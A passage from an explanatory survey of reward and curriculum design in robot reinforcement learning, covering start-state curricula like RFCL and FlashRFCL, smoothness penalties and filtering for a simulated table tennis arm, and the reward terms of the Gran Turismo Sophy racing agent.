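An episode that starts near the goal needs little time, so Tao and colleagues limit each episode to $1 + (T - t)/\varphi$ steps. With $\varphi = 3$, the value in their experiments, an agent that starts at the beginning of a 90-step demonstration ($t = 0$, $T = 90$) gets 31 steps.

They tested these choices on precise manipulation tasks with five demonstrations each, and counted the training steps needed to succeed almost every time from the demonstrations' starting states.

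| Choice of starts | Time limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random points on the demonstrations | Adjusted | More than 1,000,000 |
| One start step shared by all demonstrations | Adjusted | 415,000 |
| A separate start step for each demonstration | Fixed | 335,000 |
| A separate start step for each demonstration | Adjusted | 241,000 |

Random points did badly here, although they had worked for Popov and colleagues. One difference is that their controller could produce a new path for every episode, whereas Tao and colleagues had five fixed recordings.

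With enough simulation, the designer may not need to choose the order of the starts. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) generated a wide variety of starts without demonstrations: the gripper far from the object, touching it, holding it in the air, or holding it near the goal. They drew from these at random throughout training. The agent still succeeded first from starts near the goal and later from everywhere. This took a very large number of parallel simulations, and with fewer the agent made progress only near the goal. The reward also included terms for distance, so the agent did not rely on the starts alone for guidance.

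### From one starting state to all of them

An arm trained backward along a single recording can solve the task when the objects start where they did in that recording. If the cube starts 10 cm away from that position, the arm may fail every time. RFCL therefore has a second stage, the forward curriculum, which trains the arm to succeed from the task's ordinary starting states.

The algorithm draws about a thousand starts from the task's own initial-state distribution and scores each by the agent's recent record there:

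- 3 if the agent sometimes succeeds, but less than 75% of the time
- 2 if it never succeeds
- 1 if it succeeds at least 75% of the time

Training uses higher-scoring starting positions more often. The agent learns most from positions where it sometimes succeeds. A position where it always fails gives no learning signal yet, but the agent may come to solve it as it improves at similar ones, so that position ranks above one the agent has already mastered.

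FlashRFCL weights each start by its rank to the power of −10, so the second-ranked start gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first. To keep the scores up to date, it bases only 70% of the choice on this ranking and the other 30% on how long ago the agent last tried each start.

With one demonstration, the agent may also fail from nearly all of the thousand starts. Choi and colleagues therefore fill half of the list with starts that resemble the demonstration's. They draw 102,400 candidates and sort them into ten bands by distance from the demonstration's starting state. They take the most from the nearest band and progressively fewer from those further out. The other half is a random sample, so that training still covers the whole task.

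### One demonstration and one hour

Choi and colleagues tested FlashRFCL on 14 simulated tasks with sparse rewards. Eleven were tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes, inserting a peg from the side and pushing a T-shaped block into place. In the other three, a four-legged robot had to reach a target and a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl or move a box. With a single demonstration per task, the average success rate came close to 100% within an hour on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

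None of the three baselines achieved this. The first was the original RFCL. The second was RLPD, which mixes demonstration data into training but does not reset along the recordings. The third was a version of RLPD rebuilt on the same fast learning algorithm as FlashRFCL. The rebuilt version is the most informative comparison because it also had the demonstrations and the parallel simulation, but not the curriculum. The two older methods were slow partly because they ran with far fewer parallel simulations.

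Further experiments tested individual parts of the method:

- Removing the demonstrator's actions and keeping only the recorded states made little difference, so most of the benefit comes from the starts rather than from imitation.
- With only 16 parallel simulations, drawing the forward starts evenly often led to low success rates, and the agent never learned to stack cubes. Favouring starts near the demonstration helped substantially. With 1,024 simulations, the choice mattered much less.
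- Training time fell as the number of simulations rose to about 1,024, and increased beyond that.
- Replacing the learning algorithm with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, made training fail completely.

Choi and colleagues conclude from the PPO result that this approach works best with algorithms that store and reuse old experience, whereas PPO discards its data after each update. However, Hermann and colleagues trained with PPO from demonstration states and a sparse reward, and Yin and colleagues used it with their varied starts, so the failure is specific to this approach. Yin and colleagues' method also beat a curriculum along 100 demonstrations, but they ran that curriculum with PPO, which may have weakened it, so the result doesn't settle whether varied starts are better.

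RFCL's success can also depend on which demonstrations it gets. On the peg task, Tao and colleagues found that only two of five training runs succeeded with one set of five demonstrations, while every run succeeded with another set. When they chose sets at random, only one of 30 runs failed.

### Resets need a simulator

All of these methods restore the world to a chosen state thousands of times, so *FlashRFCL* and the original RFCL train in simulation, and the policy then has to transfer to a real robot. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) has the same requirement, although it restores saved mid-task states in only 30% of resets and starts the rest from the default pose.

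Popov and colleagues suggested having a person or an existing controller perform the first part of the task on the real robot, with the learner taking over after a random number of steps. The learner then starts from different points along a successful path without anyone having to restore a saved state, but someone still has to put the objects back after every attempt.

Policies trained in simulation can be much less reliable on real robots. Hermann and colleagues' block-stacking policy succeeded in 91% of simulated trials but 12 of 20 real ones (60%), and their policy for putting a block in a box went from 94% to 17 of 20 (85%). Yin and colleagues first trained policies with full knowledge of the simulated objects' positions, which succeeded in at least 89% of simulated trials on each of three tasks. They then used those policies to train one that worked from camera images. On real hardware,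 it inserted a peg in 85% of trials, screwed in a table leg in 56%, and inserted a drawer in 15%.

### Why the starts leave the optimum alone

Added reward terms can change which behaviour is best, but in theory a change of starts cannot. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$. If episodes start according to a distribution $\rho$, the policy's overall expected return is

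$$J_\rho(\pi) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,V^\pi(s).$$

A policy that is optimal from every state is also optimal for every initial-state distribution. It maximizes each $V^\pi(s)$ in the sum, and because the weights $\rho(s)$ are never negative, it also maximizes the sum, whatever the weights are.

A policy that works from the training starts may not work from the ordinary starts, because training from a few starts doesn't teach it what to do in states it never encounters. Florensa and colleagues therefore require the training starts and the ordinary starts to cover the same states. RFCL's first stage does not meet this condition, so the forward curriculum has to extend training to the missing states.

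The argument also depends on the rest of the task staying the same, but RFCL uses adjusted time limits during the first stage. An arm that copied a 90-step demonstration exactly would run out of time at step 31, so the agent has to finish about three times as fast.

A real policy network may also be unable to act optimally from every state at once. Suppose it can learn only one of two grips. Grip A always succeeds when the object is on the left and succeeds 40% of the time when it is on the right. Grip B succeeds 70% of the time on either side. If 80% of training starts have the object on the left, grip A is better, with an overall success rate of 88%. If 80% have it on the right, grip A's rate falls to 52% and grip B is better. The designer's choice of starts therefore determines which grip the robot uses, even though the reward is the same.

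### Which success the arm finds

Starting positions also influence which behaviour an agent learns when several are equally good. An agent that has learned to finish from one grasp will succeed whenever it happens to reach that grasp, so training reinforces movements that lead there. Another grasp might work just as well, but the agent has had less practice finishing from it.

Florensa and colleagues saw a simple version of this in a maze. With starts spread evenly, the few early successes sometimes all came from one side of the goal. The policy then learned to head in that direction from everywhere, so some agents only learned to reach the goal from that side. Concentrating the starts around the goal made this less likely.

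Reverse curriculum generation can also cover starting positions unevenly, because it generates each round of starts from the previous one. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (2021), Chiu, Lee and colleagues used the method to train two agents to grasp a block with a simulated arm, changing only the random initialisation. The agents learned to succeed from noticeably different starting regions. Training four agents in parallel and periodically swapping the networks that predict their returns gave broader coverage.

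However, the starting states do not determine how the arm learns to solve the task. Yin and colleagues included many starts in which the gripper already held the object, but on the drawer task the trained arm repeatedly flipped the drawer and then pushed it into the cabinet instead of using a stable grasp. Hermann and colleagues' arm likewise took only its starting states from human demonstrations. The stacking demonstrations averaged 164 steps, and the learned movement took 73.

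That difference is good for productivity, but it also means that a smooth demonstration doesn't guarantee smooth robot motion. An agent that learns only from the demonstrator's states and a success reward isn't trained to move the way the demonstrator did between those states.

### How the arm moves

Florensa, Popov, Tao, Choi and their colleagues measured how often their agents succeeded or how much reward the agents earned, and how much training that took. They did not measure smoothness, so it is unknown how smoothly FlashRFCL's successful arms move.

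We might expect these arms to hurry, because discounting makes a later success worth less. Florensa and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.998 to encourage the agent to reach the goal quickly. FlashRFCL uses 0.95 on six of its tasks, including cube stacking, which makes a success that comes 20 steps later worth only 36% as much. Florensa and colleagues also noticed in their videos that the arm had learned to exploit contact with the peg and the lock instead of avoiding it. Contact can help with a tight fit, but a designer worried about wear or breakage would want to know how hard the arm pushes.

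A success rate can hide obvious clumsiness. Yin and colleagues counted how often their real robot finished without dropping the object and picking it up again. For the peg, the figure was 22%, compared with an overall success rate of 85%. Recovering from a drop is valuable, but someone watching would not call most of those successes smooth.

Several of the teams tried to improve the quality of movement by means other than the choice of starting states. Yin and colleagues' reward penalises large or rapidly changing actions on every task. For the real robot, they also gradually reduced the range of actions available to the policy, to encourage smaller and smoother motions. On their most precise task, plugging in a charger, Tao and colleagues limited the action range to 125% of the size of the demonstrated actions. This sped up learning and led to policies with smaller actions, which they thought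 would transfer more easily to a real robot.

Hermann and colleagues reduced the reward for success if the gripper or block hit the edges of the box, or if the bottom block moved during stacking. The penalty applied only to successful attempts, so an arm that was still failing could explore without losing reward. That avoids the problem where penalties for movement outweigh the rare reward for success, and the robot learns to stand still.

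Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, give the clearest measurements of what a success reward leaves out. They used a parallel version of RFCL to generate demonstrations for training other robots. With the success reward alone, the agent tended to find one direct, fast solution and repeat it, so they added a reward for variety among successful attempts. They also checked the successes for unwanted contact, excessive force and movement of the bowl or board that should have stayed still. Without a safety penalty in training, only 31% of successes passed these checks when the task was to put a banana in a bowl, and 24% passed on a peg task.

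A penalty on unwanted contact and excessive insertion force raised these shares to 50% and 46%. On the peg task, it cut unwanted contact by more than two thirds. However, the board that held the peg's hole moved 13.1 cm on average, up from 10.5 cm. The penalty did not cover this movement.

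## A simulated table tennis arm that needed both remedies

Gao, Graesser and colleagues (2020), in *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to return balls. Unlike most of the teams that started their arms next to the goal, they measured how the arm moved as well as how often it succeeded. They began with the simplest reward for the task, 1 if the ball lands on the opponent's side of the table and 0 otherwise. They noted that this reward ignores smoothness and playing style, and that it gives a learner little information while successes are rare.

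They added that learners with sparse rewards are more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be better. The arm got stuck this way when they wanted it to play both forehand and backhand, and they had to change both the reward and the throws to get past it.

### The arm and its two training methods

The robot was an industrial arm with six rotating joints. It stood on two rails that let it slide across and behind the table, and these counted as two more joints, for eight in total. A neural network set the speed of every joint a hundred times a second, based on the last eight readings of the joint positions and the ball's position. It had no separate program to predict the ball's path and no human strokes to copy. Each episode was a single throw, and the simulator left out air drag and spin.

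Gao and colleagues scored each trained policy on 2,500 throws. They counted a hit if the paddle touched the ball, and a success if the ball then landed on the opponent's side.

The sparse reward in their experiments gave 1 for a hit and another 1 for a success, which was slightly more generous than the reward they started from. The hit reward is a progress term, and it matters most at the start. An untrained network touched about 2% of balls thrown to the forehand side and returned practically none. A batch of 100 throws therefore has an 87% chance of containing at least one hit, so the learner gets a reward to learn from almost immediately.

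They compared two training methods. Evolutionary search adds random numbers to the network's parameters, plays some throws with the altered network, and shifts the parameters towards the alterations that earned more. If $F(\theta)$ is the expected return with parameters $\theta$, and $g$ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, the direction of the shift is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma g)\,g\big],$$

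where $\sigma$ sets the size of the alterations. Only the total return of a throw enters the estimate, so it makes no difference when during the throw the reward arrived. If every altered network earns 0, the estimate is 0, just as in a policy-gradient method.

The other method was PPO, the policy-gradient method that failed in the FlashRFCL experiments. PPO randomly varies individual actions and changes the parameters only during the update.

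The first experiments used throws that landed between 20 cm on the backhand side of the centre line and 70 cm on the forehand side. Evolutionary search learned to return 89% of them with a network of about 1,000 parameters. The best PPO policies returned 70%, and the largest used about 36,000 parameters, including a second network that predicts future reward. The comparison is unequal, though, because evolutionary search practised on 22.7 million throws and PPO on at most 1.2 million.

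### Penalties for rough movement

Evolutionary search maximised the undiscounted return, and the ball's flight largely fixed the time of the stroke, so the sparse reward did not favour a fast swing. It did not discourage one either. Gao and colleagues therefore added seven penalties:

- hitting the table or the arm itself
- turning the base joint too far backwards
- bringing the paddle too close to the table
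- bringing a joint too close to the end of its range
- exceeding a speed limit
- exceeding an acceleration limit
- exceeding a jerk limit

The last three apply only above a threshold, so an arm already under all three limits gains nothing by moving more smoothly. The table shows the results of evolutionary search with different sets of penalties. The movement figures are average maximum values, useful only for comparing one arm with another.

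| Penalties added to the sparse reward | Success | Jerk | Acceleration | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Collisions, base joint | 87% | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Collisions, base joint, paddle height, joint range | 91% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| All except joint range | 96% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| All seven | 90% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

With all seven penalties, jerk fell by more than a quarter and the arm returned about as many balls as before. The success rates of 89% and 90% are effectively tied, because random variation in the throws can move a rate near 90% by about a percentage point. We would expect this if many different swings return the ball equally well and the penalties only affect which one the arm uses.

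The arm may simply have slowed down. If it had followed the same path at 2.9/3.4 of the speed, its jerk would have fallen with the cube of that ratio, from 4.0 to about 2.5. It fell only to 2.9. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over joints and throws, but it gives no sign that the arm also found a smoother path.

More surprisingly, jerk fell to 3.2 before Gao and colleagues penalised speed, acceleration or jerk. Perhaps an arm that has to keep its paddle off the table and its joints away from their limits cannot swing so wildly.

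The 96% is harder to interpret. At face value, the joint-range penalty reduced performance by six percentage points and made the movement rougher. But two training runs with the same reward can end in different policies, and Gao and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. In *Robotic Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues (2023) describe later work on a physical version of this robot. To study how well policies transferred to hardware, they trained ten for each simulator setting and tested only those that had earned more than 97.5% of the maximum return. That selection would have been pointless if every run had turned out equally well. The table is therefore good evidence that the penalties did this learner no serious harm, but it does not reliably show which set of penalties is best.

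### When the penalties cost success

Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalties improve style "with little or no cost in success rate". To show how widely that holds, the next table compares the sparse reward with the full set of penalties for each method and network they tried. The full-table throws landed up to 70 cm to either side of the centre line.

| Throws | Method | Success, sparse | Success, with penalties | Jerk, sparse | Jerk, with penalties |
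|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand | Evolutionary search | 89% | 90% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Forehand | Evolutionary search, plain network | 67% | 46% | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Forehand | PPO, small network | 22% | 33% | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Forehand | PPO, medium network | 70% | 50% | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| Forehand | PPO, large network | 70% | 62% | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Full table | Evolutionary search | 39% | 48% | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Full table | PPO, small network | 18% | 1% | 6.3 | 2.0 |
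| Full table | PPO, medium network | 21% | 4% | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Full table | PPO, large network | 34% | 31% | 9.2 | 4.2 |

The penalties made the arm smoother, reducing jerk in all nine comparisons, but they also lowered success in six of them, sometimes by 20 percentage points. The penalties left success intact only when the arm was trained by evolutionary search with its usual network.

The small PPO network on the full table did worst. With the penalties, it touched only 52% of the balls, down from 89%, and returned 1%. This looks like a milder version of the failure in which an arm learns to stand still because movement penalties outweigh a rare reward. If so, its jerk was low partly because it attempted fewer hits.

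Gao and colleagues suggest that PPO may produce more sensitive, mobile policies that are harder to make smooth. Its way of exploring may also contribute, because randomising actions during the swing makes the arm jerky and so incurs the penalties. Evolutionary search instead alters the network's parameters and keeps them fixed for a whole throw, so the arm can still move smoothly while exploring. PPO also had only about a twentieth as much practice as evolutionary search.

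The "plain" network in the table is an ordinary fully connected one, which treats the eight recent readings as unrelated inputs. The usual network was convolutional, which means it slides the same small filters along the sequence of readings. Under the sparse reward, the convolutional network had a jerk of 4.0 and the plain one 11.1. With all seven penalties, the plain network's jerk was still 7.6. In this experiment, switching from the plain network to the convolutional one smoothed the motion more than adding all the penalties did, although it left the reward unchanged.

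The training method also affected smoothness. The smoothest PPO arm with penalties had a jerk of 4.1 on forehand throws, about the same as an arm trained with evolutionary search and no penalties. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to play matches against people. They used a form of evolutionary search because PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, gave noticeably jerkier actions.

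### Filtering the commands

A designer can also smooth the network's commands before they reach the motors, without changing the reward. A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones, and its cutoff frequency is roughly where the weakening begins. Gao and colleagues added such filters to the arm that already had all seven penalties.

| Filter cutoff | Success | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
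| No filter | 90% | 2.9 |
| 10 Hz | 88% | 1.9 |
| 5 Hz | 80% | 1.9 |
| 3 Hz | 79% | 2.0 |
| 2 Hz | 84% | 1.8 |

Every filtered arm moved more smoothly than any arm in the penalty experiments. The 10 Hz filter looks like a good tradeoff, since it removed a third of the remaining jerk while lowering performance by two percentage points.

The same approach failed on the full table. With a 3 Hz filter, success dropped from 48% to 8%, although the arm still touched 98% of the balls. It could get the paddle to the ball but not angle it well enough to send the ball back. Delay is probably part of the reason. A simple first-order filter with a 3 Hz cutoff delays slow changes by about 53 milliseconds, compared with 16 at 10 Hz, and these throws cover the length of the table in 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. A filter also applies equally to every command, whereas an arm with a jerk penalty can accept the penalty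 when a difficult ball is worth it. (A later match-playing robot from Sony also keeps smoothness out of the reward.)

The filter results also hint at how much performance varies by chance between training runs. A 2 Hz filter is stricter than a 3 Hz one and should make the task harder, yet the arm with the 2 Hz filter returned five percentage points more of the balls. That difference is too large to come from luck in 2,500 throws. If it comes from variation between training runs, the gap between 90% and 96% in the penalty experiments could too, though the 20-point losses are less likely to.

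### Why the arm learned only a forehand

A right-handed player usually hits balls on the right with a forehand, with the palm facing the ball, and balls on the left with a backhand, with the back of the hand facing the ball. Gao and colleagues wanted one network to learn both strokes and choose between them.

The simulated arm was trained on the full table with the sparse reward and all seven penalties. After 15,000 updates, it used a forehand for every shot and returned 23.6% of balls on the forehand side and 0.8% on the backhand side.

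The forehand-only arm still touched 80.8% of the balls on the backhand side, so it was already collecting most of the hit reward there without a backhand. It was stuck near a local maximum. Small improvements to the forehand increased the reward immediately, but returning those balls well would have required a different stroke, and the movements halfway between a forehand and a backhand are presumably worse than either.

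A system with both strokes eventually returned 94% of the balls, earning far more sparse reward than a one-stroke player would. A reward for using the right stroke is therefore a style term that can also help the learner find successful behavior.

The overall success rate of this forehand-only arm was 11.8%, but the table above gives 48% for what appears to be the same method, reward and range of throws. The paper doesn't explain the gap. It could be due to different amounts of training or random variation between runs, and either would be a reason not to read much into small differences in the experiments that follow.

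### Rewarding the right pose

Gao and colleagues defined one reference pose for the forehand and one for the backhand. Let $d_F$ be the arm's smallest distance from the forehand pose during a throw, measured over all joints together, and let $d_B$ be the same for the backhand pose. They tried three pose rewards, given here for a ball thrown to the forehand side. For a ball thrown to the backhand side, F and B swap.

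| Pose reward | Formula | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | $1 - d_F$ | Coming near the right pose |
| Contrast | $w\,(d_B - d_F)$ | Coming nearer the right pose than the wrong one |
| Time | $w\,(t_F - t_B)$ | Spending time before contact in the right pose |

In the time reward, $t_F$ is the share of time steps before contact in which two particular joints are both in the forehand half of their range. The weight $w$ shrinks near the centre of the table, where either stroke is reasonable.

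Suppose the two reference poses are a distance $D$ apart, half the balls go to each side, and $w = 1$. An arm that always takes the forehand pose earns an average closeness reward of $1 - D/2$, while an arm that always chooses correctly earns 1, an advantage of $D/2$. Under the contrast reward, the one-sided arm earns $D$ on one side and $-D$ on the other, for an average of 0, while the correct arm earns $D$, so the advantage doubles to $D$. An arm could also collect the full closeness reward by sweeping through both poses on every throw, but this would earn nothing under the contrast reward.

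The results after 15,000 updates fit this reasoning. Gao and colleagues judged from video which strokes each arm used.

| Pose reward | Success, forehand side | Success, backhand side | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0.8% | Forehand only |
| Closeness | 28.4% | 6.3% | Forehand only |
| Contrast | 1.4% | 3.3% | Both |
| Time | 1.3% | 0.4% | Both |

With the closeness reward, the arm could still score higher by improving its forehand at the expense of its backhand. The other two rewards produced both strokes, but the arms trained with them returned almost no balls. Anyone who chose the most successful policy at this point would have discarded the two that played in the desired style.

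### How two-stroke play collapsed

The two-stroke arms then made very slow progress. Gao and colleagues blame the success reward, which pays nothing for a return that narrowly misses the table. They tried a larger bonus for landing the ball, and they tried a dense reward of

$$\max(1 - d,\,-2),$$

where $d$ is the smallest distance between the returned ball and the opponent's side of the table. A ball that lands earns 1, and with distances in metres, a ball that misses by 30 cm earns 0.7.

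Even with the contrast reward, adding a distance reward or a landing bonus could ruin the arm's second stroke. When the distance reward was present from the beginning, the arm returned 18.9% of balls on the forehand side and 2.7% on the backhand side. The second stroke also collapsed with a landing bonus of 1. In both cases, the stronger reward for good returns probably made it worthwhile again to improve one stroke and neglect the other.

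In one collapse, the researchers took an arm that could already play both forehands and backhands and trained it further with the distance and contrast rewards. It began to take a backhand pose for every ball, then moved its shoulder joint in a way that reduced the penalties. The contrast reward adds up the distance over all the joints, so an arm can get closer to the forehand pose by moving one joint, without ever playing a forehand.

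The time reward depends only on two other joints, so it gives no reward for moving the shoulder. More generally, Gao and colleagues explain that in their experience the more prescriptive contrast reward speeds up early learning, while the more flexible time reward works better once the arm has learned both strokes.

### Widening the range of throws

The arm had most trouble learning two strokes for balls that landed near the centre. Gao and colleagues therefore removed those balls for part of the training. Their schedule had three stages:

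1. Train on the full table with the sparse reward, the seven penalties and the contrast reward.
2. Add the distance reward, replace the contrast reward with the time reward, and throw only balls that land between 50 and 70 cm from the centre line, on either side.
3. As the arm improves, widen each band to 30–70 cm, then to 10–70 cm, and finally to the full table.

The first stage can take about 15,000 updates. Stage lengths vary because of randomness in training, and someone has to decide when to start the next one.

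This changes the initial-state distribution, which in theory does not change the best policy, as with the arms that started next to the goal. Those curricula shortened the task, but here the arm has to play a complete stroke from the first throw. The narrow bands make the choice of stroke obvious.

Narrow bands alone made matters worse. Trained from the start on balls at 50–70 cm, with no pose reward, the arm touched 73.6% of the balls on the forehand side and none on the backhand side. The result was similar when training started with the 30–70 cm band or included the closeness reward. With balls across the full table, the arm had used only its forehand but still reached most balls on the backhand side. It had probably learned to reach across gradually from balls near the middle, which the narrow bands removed.

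With the contrast reward and throws restricted to the 30–70 cm band, the arm touched about 87% of the balls on each side and returned 9.7% on the forehand side and 7.3% on the backhand side. The pose reward got the arm to attempt both strokes, and the restricted throws let it improve both without one replacing the other.

### One network or a switch between two

The best arm trained on this schedule returned 80% of balls across the full table, with 78% on the forehand side and 81% on the backhand side. A single network learned both strokes without being manually divided into forehand and backhand parts.

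Gao and colleagues also built a simpler system by training separate forehand and backhand policies and writing a rule that chose between them based on where the ball would land. This system returned 94% of balls. The single network failed to return 20 balls in 100, compared with 6 for the simpler system, although Gao and colleagues describe the network as approaching that system's level.

They preferred the single network for two reasons. More complex aspects of style or strategy may not divide neatly into separate modes, and each extra mode needs its own network. These concerns are reasonable for harder tasks, but on the task they tested, the switch returned more balls and avoided the problem of one stroke displacing the other.

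The same group later used separate networks in the match-playing robot of D'Ambrosio and colleagues, which has 17 policies, 11 for the forehand and 6 for the backhand. A small learned network picks the stroke for each ball, and other software, including hand-written rules, picks the policy. Using this many policies was practical because each had only about 10,000 parameters and took 3 milliseconds to run. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, and lost to everyone more advanced.

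The policies still needed a pose reward even with separate networks. Each basic policy trained only on balls for its own stroke plus those within 20 cm of the centre. Without a reward term for moving towards a reference pose at the start of the shot, the robot sometimes used a backhand pose for forehand balls, even though that was less efficient. The team also added a mirror image of every recorded ball to the training data to correct a bias towards the forehand. The coach who worked with them said the robot's backhand was still its weaker stroke in matches.

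Other teams have divided the work differently. In *HITTER* (2025), a conventional planner predicts the ball and a learned controller moves a humanoid robot's body. The robot plays both strokes and has kept up rallies of 106 shots with people. *Diff-Muscle* (2026) notes that a growing number of table tennis systems use such a hierarchy.

### How much help the hit and the return need

Results from two recent robots seem to conflict on whether a sparse reward is enough. In *PACE*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid 1.2 metres tall to step towards the ball and return it, using one network for the arms and legs. They could not get a working policy with rewards only for hitting and returning the ball. They replaced these with dense rewards based on predictions of the ball's flight.

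Before contact, the simulator computes the highest point the ball will reach after it bounces. The robot loses more reward the farther its paddle is from that point and the farther its body is from a place where the arm could reach it. These penalties don't apply within a tolerance or near the end of the ball's flight, so the robot can still choose its own point of contact. At contact, the simulator scores the stroke by predicting where the ball will land and how high it will cross the net, so the robot gets feedback on a near miss before the ball comes down. Prompt feedback is useful to PPO, the training algorithm used here, because PPO has to estimate which actions led to the reward, whereas evolutionary search uses only the total.

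The robot took longer to learn to hit the ball when Hu and colleagues removed the guidance before contact, and it never learned the right paddle speed and angle when they removed the guidance on the return.

The complete method returned 94% of a mixture of long and short serves in simulation. On the real robot, it touched 29 of 31 balls and returned 19, or 61%. With so few balls, the true return rate could be from about 44% to 76%. All the serves went to the forehand side, so the robot never had to choose between strokes, which had caused Gao and colleagues so much trouble.

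Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, found the opposite for hitting. Their robot is a four-jointed arm that air-powered artificial muscles move through tendons. They also used PPO, but a single reward for the first contact with the ball was enough to train the hit without further shaping. For the return, they used a dense reward based on how close the ball lands to the centre of the opponent's side.

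The results are compatible, because a humanoid is much less likely to hit the ball by accident than the muscle-driven arm is. The arm has a fixed base and was trained on 100 recorded trajectories from a ball launcher with fixed settings. The humanoid has to keep its balance and step to the right place before its paddle can touch the ball. Gao's arm was more like the muscle-driven one in this respect, since even an untrained network hit 2% of forehand balls, and every version trained by evolutionary search on the sparse reward hit at least 97%. Gao's arm had difficulty returning the ball, and both newer robots received dense rewards for that part of the task.

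A sparse reward for returning the ball can work if the rest of the task is simple enough. In *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning ...* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent chooses only the racket's angle at contact, once per throw. Other software predicts the ball's path and moves the racket to meet it. With balls at 3 metres per second and a reward only for landing the ball on the opponent's side, the agent returned 92% of balls after 600 throws.

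Denser rewards helped more with faster balls. At 4 metres per second, after 900 throws, the agent returned 60% of balls with the landing reward alone. It returned 82% when the reward also graded failures, for instance by how low the ball struck the net, and graded successes by how far the ball landed from a target. It returned 98% with a third version, which began with a flat reward for any successful return and gradually gave more weight to accuracy.

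Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum that, like Gao's bands of throws, moved from easier balls to harder ones. Training from scratch with balls at 5 metres per second had difficulty converging, so they trained the agent at 3 metres per second first and then moved to 5.

### Smoothness outside the simulator

Gao and colleagues trained and tested their arm in the same simulator, so their success rates reflect how well it had adapted to that simulator's physics. Small errors in simulated physics can greatly affect performance on a real robot. In their 2023 hardware tests, D'Ambrosio and colleagues used the same compact type of network and gave one point for hitting the ball and one for returning it. Policies trained with their best simulator settings scored 1.83 out of 2 on the real robot, but making the simulated ball 2% bouncier during training reduced the score by 25%.

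The penalties may also help policies succeed on a real robot, a benefit that tests in simulation would miss. Schneider and colleagues penalised large changes in the commands to their muscle-driven arm. When they cut the weight of this penalty to a fifth, the policies became more jittery and succeeded less often on the real robot, in table tennis and in two other tasks. Their simulator was less accurate for jittery movements because it had learned how the muscles behave from fairly smooth ones.

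## A racing agent that had to learn etiquette

Gao and colleagues could write each style penalty as a limit on something the simulator already measured, such as the table tennis arm's speed or jerk. In motor racing, drivers should race hard but fairly, a style requirement that nobody can measure as directly. Human judges called stewards decide whether a collision was acceptable and who caused it. Their rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend on context, such as how the contact affected the cars in the next few moments.

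Sony AI ran into this problem with Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. A neural network controlled the steering, throttle and brake ten times a second. Its inputs included the shape of the track ahead and the positions and velocities of nearby cars. The game also signaled when the agent's car touched another, but not which driver was at fault.

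### Eight reward terms

Wurman and colleagues added up eight reward terms at every step, with weights that they tuned by hand for each track. None of the terms rewarded winning. A reward at the finish line would have had almost no influence on most of the race, because at a discount factor of 0.9896 and ten decisions a second, a reward loses half its value in under seven seconds and more than 99.8% of it in a minute.

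| Term | Reward for one step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | $\ell' - \ell$, or 0 while off the course |
| Leaving the course | $-(o' - o)\,v'^2$ |
| Touching a wall | $-(w' - w)\,v'^2$ |
| Tyre slip | $-\sum_{i=1}^{4} \min(\lvert \rho_i' \rvert, 1)\,\lvert \alpha_i' \rvert$ |
| Passing | $\sum_i (L_i - L_i')$ over nearby opponents |
| Any collision | −1 if the car touches another car |
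| Rear-ending | $-\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}_i' \rVert^2$ over the cars ahead that it hits |
| Unsporting collision | −1 if the contact meets certain conditions |

A prime marks the value at the end of the step. Here $\ell$ is the distance along the centre line, $o$ is the total time spent off the course, $w$ is the total time spent touching a wall, and $v$ is the speed. For each tyre, $\rho_i$ is the slip ratio and $\alpha_i$ is the angle between the slip and the tyre's forward direction. $L_i$ is how far opponent $i$ is ahead of the agent, and is negative if the opponent is behind. The bold letters are the velocities of the agent and the opponent.

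The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where cars exceed 300 km/h. It covered rear-ending or sideswiping an opponent on a straight, and any collision in a curve unless an opponent had run into the agent from behind. Training for Sarthe left out the tyre-slip penalty and made the off-course penalty proportional to speed rather than to speed squared.

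The reward for progress gave the agent something to learn from immediately. Within a few hours it could get around a track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference dataset. In solo tests on the Lago Maggiore track, removing the off-course penalty lowered the share of clean laps from 98% to 90% and slowed laps from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds.

But an agent rewarded only for progress may not try to win. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, because following earned plenty of progress reward without the risk of a crash. The passing term rewards the agent for every metre it gains on an opponent between 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind, and penalises it for every metre it loses. An agent that passes and then drops back earns no net reward, so it can't earn reward by looping the way the circling bicycle did.

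### Three attempts at a collision penalty

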